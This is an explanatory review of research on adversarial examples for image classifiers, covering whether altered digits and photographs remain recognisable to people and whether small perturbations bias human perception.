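Every substituted word in a text is visible, unlike a slightly altered pixel in an image. But readers usually don't have the original to compare it with, so they may not notice a substitute that fits the sentence. Replacing "clever" with "smart" in a film review would probably go unnoticed, while "canny" might look odd. An attacker can also make a change that readers can't see, though a program can easily find it, by replacing a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet, such as a Latin "a" with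 a Cyrillic one.

Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people in 2023 about texts altered by word-substitution attacks. They concluded that existing attacks were impractical wherever people would read the text. Even when every substitute is close in meaning to the original word, the resulting sentence may sound unnatural.

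## Do people still recognise the original content?

If people no longer recognise the original content of an altered image, the network's new answer may not be an error. Scattered changes to an image of a digit rarely prevent recognition, but a change of 8/255 to a small photograph sometimes does.

### Recognising altered digits

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They showed participants original digits and digits altered with JSMA, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

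| Images | Identified as a digit | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Below 14.29% of pixels changed to white | 95% | 90% |
| More pixels changed to white | – | 71% |

Another group saw digits with pixel changes of different strengths and named 95% correctly overall. When the attack changed pixels by at most 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, people did about as well as on unaltered digits. Accuracy fell to 90% when the attack raised pixels by the full 1, and to 90.5% when it lowered them by 1. Weaker changes therefore keep digits easier to read, but JSMA then has to change more pixels to fool the network.

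The attack reached its target in 97.10% of attempts within the limit of 14.29%. If people recognise the successful images as often as the others, about 87% of attempts (0.971 × 0.9) produce an image that the network misclassifies and a person still names correctly.

Papernot and colleagues asked people to name the digit, not to say whether anyone had altered it, so their experiment doesn't support their conclusion that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation".

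The participant numbers are also puzzling. The three groups had 74, 184 and 203 members, 461 in total, so some people may have taken part more than once. Each person was supposed to see three images, but the group of 184 judged 1,707 images, about 9 each, and the group of 203 judged 5,355, about 26 each. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the percentages are less certain than they would be if a different person had judged each image. Papernot and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

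Digits are also an easy case, because they have bold strokes on a plain background, there are only ten possible answers, and scattered white pixels hide little of the shape. People can also recognise heavily altered photographs if the classes are distinct enough. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), participants sorted photographs altered with geometric masks into ten ImageNet classes, with no time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply even at the easy level. Each level had only 25 photographs, so the test could miss a small drop in recognition.

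### Photographs that people also get wrong

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255, the best result at the time. They then asked people to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

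Three members of the research team classified each attacked image, rated their confidence as low or high, and then did the same for the unaltered version. Their accuracy was 25% lower on average for the attacked images, and at least 21% lower for each person. GPT-4, which saw only the attacked images, classified 44.12% of them correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be 90.46%. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. The three people averaged about 1,675 correct answers on the other 2,629, and 7,371 + 1,675 = 9,046.

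Nobody showed people the 7,371 images, so the true figure could be lower. The attack may have made some of them unrecognisable even though the network still gave the original label. People also make some mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 × 32 pixels.

The attack doesn't explain all of the remaining error either. People got about 64% of the attacked images right, so their accuracy on the unaltered versions must have been about 85% or 89%, depending on whether "25% lower" is a proportion or percentage points. They would then have made 300 to 400 mistakes on the same images without any attack, which leaves the attack responsible for about 6 of the 9.5 points of error. The images were probably harder than average before the attack, since the network misclassifies about 630 test images even unaltered.

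### What counts as an invalid image

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer fits its original label. Because some correct answers are lucky guesses, they counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) named it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

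In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object. The rule depends only on the attacked versions, so some of the 727 images may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

Removing the invalid images from the benchmark raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, since it classifies 7,371 of the remaining 9,273 images correctly. Average human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, but it has to rise because the rule removes images that most of the judges got wrong. The network's increase is more informative because it shows that over a quarter of the network's apparent failures may not have been clear failures.

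The sample is a serious weakness because it consisted of only three researchers who know CIFAR-10 well. They may recognise more than ordinary viewers would, or respond differently to unclear images. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and published an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

### Is there a limit near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far robust accuracy could rise with more computation. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted this formula to the loss:

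L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. This version assumes the artificial images match the quality of real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink to zero and the loss approaches E, estimated at 0.48.

They then converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

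A loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 89.8% robust accuracy, close to the 90.46% estimated for people. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy is impossible at this perturbation budget because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Training a network even to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network.

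The agreement between the two figures is suggestive but not strong evidence for a limit at exactly 90%. Another formula they fitted gives E = 0.52, which the same straight line converts to about 87%. Both predictions extrapolate well beyond 74%, the highest any network had reached. The human figure also depends on the attacked network, since a different network would fail on different images.

The benchmark counts the original label as correct even if the attack has removed every visible trace of the object. A network that ignores real changes to the content could therefore score higher than people do, and experiments with digits show that this can happen.

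Later evidence also suggests that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images, originally of a house and the sea. Most of the audience chose the network's wrong label from a short list, though two images are too few to show how often this happens. In the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka, people detected over 80% of changes of this size, so an attack on a strong network may be noticeable and also change what people recognise in the image.

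### The opposite error

An attack can also change the true content without changing the network's answer. The network is then wrong because it didn't respond to the change. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call the altered input an invariance-based adversarial example.

| | People still see the original class | People see a different class |
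|---|---|---|
| **Network keeps its answer** | No error | Invariance-based adversarial example |
| **Network changes its answer** | Ordinary adversarial example | Error only if the new answer doesn't match what people see |

A simple defence shows how this can happen. Suppose a digit classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to 0 or 1, so changing them by less than 0.5 rarely affects the rounded image. This makes the classifier very robust under L-infinity. But an attacker can draw a clear grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4 by raising black pixels to 0.49. The classifier rounds the stroke back to black and still classifies the image as a 1.

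Jacobsen and colleagues made such examples automatically for MNIST, without using any particular network:

1. Start with a digit, such as an 8, and collect training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, and find the one closest to the 8.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and divide them into groups.
4. Copy different combinations of these groups onto the 8. Use an image generator's score to choose a combination that looks like a real digit of the new class.

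This version limits how many pixels change. For an L-infinity budget, the attack instead moves every pixel value in the original as far towards the chosen image's value as the budget allows.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the experiment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an editor that kept the changes within the budget. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often people saw a different digit.

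| Change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues say they counted a change as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. But for the 100 cases with 26-pixel changes, they report 55 labelled as a new digit, 34 as the original digit and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107. The earlier paper's text gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 may therefore include every case where the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it.

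All participants agreed about 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed about the other two. This suggests that many of the errors on unaltered digits in Papernot and colleagues' study came from careless answers, not hard-to-read digits.

The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether people still recognise the original digit. JSMA changed an average of 32 pixels in its successful attacks, and people usually still saw the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues' method changed only about 26 pixels but made people see a different digit about half the time, because it put the pixels where they formed new strokes.

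### A correct proof of the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested their examples on a certified network. Its designers had proved that it gives the original label to at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change within an L-infinity limit of 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples made at this limit, the network's labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, they matched people's labels 12% of the time.

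The proof correctly guarantees that the network outputs the original label, but that label is no longer right for many of these images. A network can therefore beat people on the benchmark if it still classifies a digit as a 3 after people have started to see a 5, because the benchmark counts the 3 as correct.

The same problem affects smaller budgets. The certified MNIST network of Melis and colleagues provably keeps its label for 94% of digits at a budget of 0.3. If the 50 handmade examples are typical, an attacker can turn about 26% of digits into other digits within that budget. At least 20% of digits would then be in both groups, and the network would be guaranteed to misclassify some altered version of each.

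Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a network to resist ordinary attacks makes this error more common. Among successful L-infinity changes of 0.4, an undefended network gave the same label as people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a defence called Binary-ABS. Binary-ABS had shown 60% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks at the same size limit.

The comparison depends partly on which undefended network is used. For the 26-pixel changes, Tramèr and colleagues' undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, but the earlier paper's agreed only 54% of the time, slightly less than two of the defended networks. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence with a series of networks trained in the same way with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the training budget rose. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement,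 but networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended one.

### Why no budget fits every image

A smaller budget excludes more of the changes that alter the content, but also some that don't. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. Random noise of the same L2 size is barely visible. A network that keeps the label "goldfinch" under every change of this size must also give that label to the pineapple.

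An L2 change of 19 is over six times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, so the example doesn't show that this budget is too large. But removing a small object from a photograph takes a much smaller L2 change than removing a large one.

A better measure of distance would always place images with the same content closer together than images with different content. Tramèr and colleagues prove that such a measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had it could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

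An attacker can also destroy the content without replacing it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) makes the change larger than a chosen size and adjusts it so that the network keeps its original answer. At an L2 size of about 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still classified every image correctly with almost complete confidence. A different network, which Borji used as a rough substitute for human viewers, classified 48.5% correctly. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network, but the sample was too small to establish how large the gap is.

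Random noise of the same L2 size as Borji's changes reduced the other network's accuracy to about 15%, so the changes weren't unusually destructive for their size. They were unusual because the attacked network kept its answer. Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success, because it trains a network to keep its answer when an image changes, and the attack depends on the network doing this.

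### Checking the true label

To confirm an ordinary adversarial example, an attacker therefore has to check two conditions:

C(x′) ≠ y and H(x′) = y.

C(x′) is the network's answer for the altered image, H(x′) is the answer people give, and y is the original class. The guarantees of misclassification described earlier concern only the first condition.

Counting only images that are both misclassified and valid can lower a success rate considerably. The attack on Bartoldson and colleagues' network left 26.29% of test images misclassified, but only 19.02% met both conditions.

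A mistake in an attack's code can also inflate the success rate with images that no longer show their original content. Fort examined an attack that had reportedly reduced a defence's accuracy almost to zero at 8/255. The defence, from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), combines predictions from versions of an image at different resolutions. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which Fort says overwhelmed the original content with noise. The attack's developers acknowledged the mistake. With the limit applied correctly, Fort measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, but calls this figure preliminary.

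Current networks are a poor substitute for people in checking the true label, although using them would be cheaper. On the 2,629 images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave the original label 44% of the time, compared with about 64% for people.

Robust networks don't reliably share people's judgements either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two networks confidently put in different classes. The pairs came from four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it. The average had to be about 50%, because exactly one network in each pair could match each answer, but the narrow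 range shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

The more useful comparison is with 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures that robust networks classify differently, so agreement on ordinary attacked images may be higher, but doubtful images most need checking.

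The way researchers ask people also affects the result. Someone who recognises nothing in the image will still guess correctly about 10% of the time with ten classes, and about 50% of the time with two. Papernot and colleagues let people say that an image wasn't a digit, which avoids some lucky guesses. Researchers can also combine several people's answers. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes taking the most common answer from ten people for 500 automatically altered digits, because people might not see the class the algorithm was meant to produce.

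## Are people drawn towards the network's wrong answer?

A person who correctly names an altered image of a 4 may still find it slightly more like a 9 if the network labels it a 9. Researchers have tested for this effect by asking people to guess the network's answer and by measuring whether the alteration changes people's own answers. People usually match the network more often than chance, but researchers disagree about how large the effect is and what it means.

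### Guessing what the machine said

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess the machine's answer for each picture. They ran eight experiments online, most with 200 participants. In one, they asked people to give their own labels rather than guess the machine's. Many of the experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns that show nothing in particular but a network labels as an object, such as an orange-yellow blob labelled "bagel". These have no original content to preserve, so they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. Two of the experiments used altered pictures of real things.

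Experiment 5 used 100 digits from the paper in which Papernot and colleagues introduced JSMA, which makes adversarial images using saliency maps. Participants had to guess the machine's answer for each image, and they couldn't choose the original digit. Of the 164 people whose answers counted, 89% matched the network more often than chance. Agreement was above chance for 73% of the digits.

Experiment 6 used 22 photographs altered with LaVAN, an attack that changes only a patch of the image. The patch was in the bottom right corner, and LaVAN patches can cover as little as 2% of the image. Participants chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other photographs, with five example pictures for each label. Of 195 people, 87% chose the network's label more often than chance, as did the group as a whole for every photograph. However, LaVAN's designers had noticed that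 the patch sometimes looks like a miniature version of the target class. Participants could therefore answer by looking at the patch alone, and the correct label for the photograph wasn't an option.

### Counting people or counting answers

These percentages count everyone who did better than chance, however slightly. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) points out that this can mislead. In two of the experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 fooling images. Guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough to count as agreeing with the network. By this method, 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they were blindfolded. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on as many as half of the images.

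Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of answers that matched. The table compares the two measures.

| Images | Options | People above chance | Answers that matched | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images resembling television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
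| JSMA digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a LaVAN patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

For the JSMA digits, people matched the network about 16 times in 100, compared with 11 for guessing. If everyone had a 16% chance of matching the network on each of 100 digits, about 89% would get 12 or more matches and count as above chance, as would 43% of people who guessed at random. A weak tendency shared by nearly everyone is therefore enough to explain the figure of 89%. This tendency may come from the white pixels that JSMA adds, since applying the attack to a black image produced some digits that people could recognise.

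Agreement also depends on which alternative labels people are offered. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and offered four labels for each. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. Guessing would give 25%. For example, the network labelled an image containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the similar alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was over 99% confident in its label, even though it could also have chosen any of these alternatives. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels, which doesn't help when all the labels fit.

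The choice of image also affects how often people agree with the network. When Dujmović and colleagues used the fooling images that people considered least typical of each class, agreement fell below chance. They also made new static-like images with a gradient attack, and people didn't match the network significantly more often than chance on any of these images.

These experiments show that agreement can disappear, but not how much agreement is typical. Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels for being tempting and the least typical images for being poor likenesses. All their new experiments used fooling images, so they didn't retest the JSMA digits or the LaVAN photographs. For LaVAN, a fairer test would offer a second label that also resembles the patch.

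Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people truly recognised most of the images as the network's class. They compare the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A network that has to output a label can't show this difference. They also doubt that anyone could guess the network's answer when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel, and suggest that the eye may be unable to detect such changes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the eye's limits can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people see those changes easily but ignore them.

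### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked people what a picture showed, without mentioning a machine's answer. The 38 participants chose between two classes in each session: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Not everyone did all three pairs. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast random patterns. People make mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered pictures, so a small influence on their answers is easier to detect.

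Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer from networks to people. They made changes that fooled ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 (an L-infinity limit), which is eight times the standard limit for ImageNet and large enough for people to notice.

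A visible change could cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the object. On two networks that weren't used to make the changes, the upside-down version altered fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the upright attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

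People also made more mistakes when the change was the right way up than when it was upside down. This was true of 22 of 35 people in the cat and dog sessions, 16 of 24 in the spider and snake sessions, and 23 of 32 in the vegetable sessions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same participant numbers, so it probably uses the same data. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in the error rate.

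Even aligned changes may cause errors by covering the parts people need to recognise an object, so Elsayed and colleagues ran another test in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. If the change only hid the aeroplane, people should choose the target class half the time. They chose it significantly more often in all three groups of classes. The bias was significant among their faster answers but not among the slowest third.

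The effect mostly depends on the short viewing time. Elsayed and colleagues say that these changes generally don't alter people's answers when viewing time is unlimited. In one case, people often mistook an altered image of a spider for a snake when it was shown briefly, but did better with more time.

### When people can look as long as they like

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes, with L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. With no time limit, participants compared two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. If both versions show an omelette, recognising it doesn't help participants decide which looks more like a cat, so even a faint influence from the changes can affect the choice.

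The table shows the three comparisons. Across all four budgets, the bias is the percentage of the time people chose the version that networks would favour, minus 50%.

| First version | Second version | Participants | Bias (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to look more like its own class | Changed to look less like its own class | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Changed towards another class | The same change, flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
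| Changed towards another class | Changed towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

In the first comparison, people might prefer a sharper picture. The flipped change in the second comparison has the same size and statistics, but people found the unflipped version more distorted. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran a separate control experiment, which indicated that distortion didn't explain the choices.

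The third comparison is the most convincing. People saw the same two pictures with both questions, such as which omelette looks more like a cat and which looks more like a truck, and their choices shifted with the question. A general preference for one of the pictures can't explain this. However, the questions are strange, and people may have understood them in different ways.

The bias grew with the budget but was still detectable at 2/255. At that budget, people in the third comparison chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that hadn't been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

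### Why a bias above chance isn't a misclassification

Suppose the change determines some answers and people choose at random for the rest. If the change determines 4% of answers, people will pick the predicted picture 4% + 96%/2 = 52% of the time. By the same calculation, the change determines about 71% of the network's answers. Larger budgets influence people more, but a bias of 5 to 7 points still means that the change determines only 10% to 14% of their answers.

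Even an effect this small can be statistically significant. About 2,400 independent answers are enough to distinguish 52% from 50% at the usual 5% level, and hundreds of participants can easily provide that many. The low p-values show that the bias exists, but the perturbation would almost never cause a particular person to make the specific mistake an attacker wants.

An attack on a network has to change the label it gives a picture, but the participants weren't misclassifying the pictures. Someone who says that one omelette looks slightly more like a cat than another still knows that both are omelettes. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when classifying single altered pictures without a time limit, even with perturbations of 16/255.

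Both teams worry that someone could use the effect on a large population, for example by making a politician's photograph seem less trustworthy. A bias of two points could matter across millions of viewers, but neither team tested whether altering an image this way affects trust or any judgement other than object recognition.

### Changes made with robust networks

How strongly a change affects people depends on the network used to make it. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image more directly. They showed 396 people images altered using the two networks side by side, and people more often said that the transformer's image looked like the target class. The transformer's changes also followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

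Changes made to images with adversarially trained networks seem to affect people more than changes made with standard networks. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which found that changes made with standard networks failed to affect human perception, while those made with adversarially trained networks disrupted it significantly, even at low norms. Veerabadran and colleagues found an influence from ordinary networks, but it was small enough for a less sensitive experiment to miss. People may also have noticed the changes that affected them.

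One reason may be that an ordinary network's changes contain features people could recognise, but noise hides them. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues attacked each of 200 photographs on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network, and averaged the 2,700 changes for each photograph. Changes from a single network looked like noise, but people shown only the averaged change picked the photograph's original class from a list of 20 classes 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

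These were untargeted attacks, and the averaged change looked like a negative of the original object, so adding it lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. The result shows that people can recognise what the attack removes, not that they see the network's wrong answer. Menn and colleagues say that targeted attacks more often add features of another class. This may be why Elsayed and colleagues, who attacked ten networks together, found that their changes looked less like the target class when they used fewer networks.

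Robust networks may be able to shift people's judgements without classifying images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures to make robust networks disagree, and each of the four networks matched people's choices on its own pictures only about half the time. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so unclear pictures don't explain the result. Even where all ten participants agreed, each network matched them only 45% to 55% of the time. Among the 17 other robust networks they tested, greater robustness didn't go with closer agreement with people.

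The two findings are compatible. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of real photographs. Their generated pictures could lie far outside that distance. A network can share some features with human vision, and so produce image changes that affect people, but still draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do.

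### Do adversarial examples for people exist?

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, apply the definition used for networks to people. Let H(x) be a person's answer for image x. People are vulnerable to targeted attacks if, for an arbitrary image x that they classify correctly and an arbitrary wrong class t, there is a change δ with

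H(x + δ) = t and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is small.

Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of a photograph of bananas. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale makes a standard network classify it as a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of this size would make a person do the same, though they acknowledge that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether this is true.

None of the experiments with people refutes it. Elsayed and colleagues' changes were over 12 times larger than 0.01, and worked mainly because people saw the pictures so briefly. The smallest budget that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, about 0.008, is within the limit but produced only a slight preference between two pictures. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people gave their own answers only for fooling images, which have no correct class. Wichmann and Geirhos also exclude visual illusions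 and pictures that were already hard or ambiguous, because an error on one of these doesn't show that a tiny change can turn a clear picture into something else.

The definition is demanding because it requires attacks to succeed on arbitrary images. By that standard, some robust networks wouldn't be vulnerable either, since attacks at the usual budgets fail on most of their images. Under a looser definition, people would be vulnerable if a small change could alter their answers on some images. The CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues studied may include such cases. A change of 8/255 sometimes led at least two of the three judges to see the same wrong class as the network, but some of these pictures may have been unclear even before the attack.

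Such cases also make it hard to define an error. If the true class is whatever people see, a change that makes everyone see a crocodile has produced a picture of a crocodile, and nobody is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the answer of a person with unlimited time as correct and testing people who have only a moment to look. To show that people with unlimited time can be fooled, researchers would need another standard, such as what was in front of the camera.

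The lack of known adversarial examples for people is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a network, because no one can search a person's decision boundary as they can a network's. People don't provide gradients, their answers vary from one viewing to the next, and the pictures they have already seen influence their later answers. A label-only attack could in principle use a person's answers, but it may need thousands for a single picture, and bisection relies on the same picture always getting the same answer. Researchers have therefore mostly made changes that fool networks and hoped that they would also fool people. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person may have their own weaknesses, which transfer attacks would miss.

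Wei and colleagues came closer to targeting individuals by training networks to imitate them. They first used an image generator to make digits near the boundary between two classes, such as 3 and 7, and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. For most of these images, nearly all the answers were one of the two intended digits.

They then asked 18 people to classify about 500 images each, trained a network on each person's answers, and generated new images meant to make two particular people disagree. When the two people chose different intended digits, each chose the one meant for them about 12 percentage points more often than with the earlier images. The images were ambiguous by design, so they don't meet Wichmann and Geirhos's definition. But the experiment shows that a network trained on a few hundred of a person's answers can partly predict how that person will classify an ambiguous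 image.
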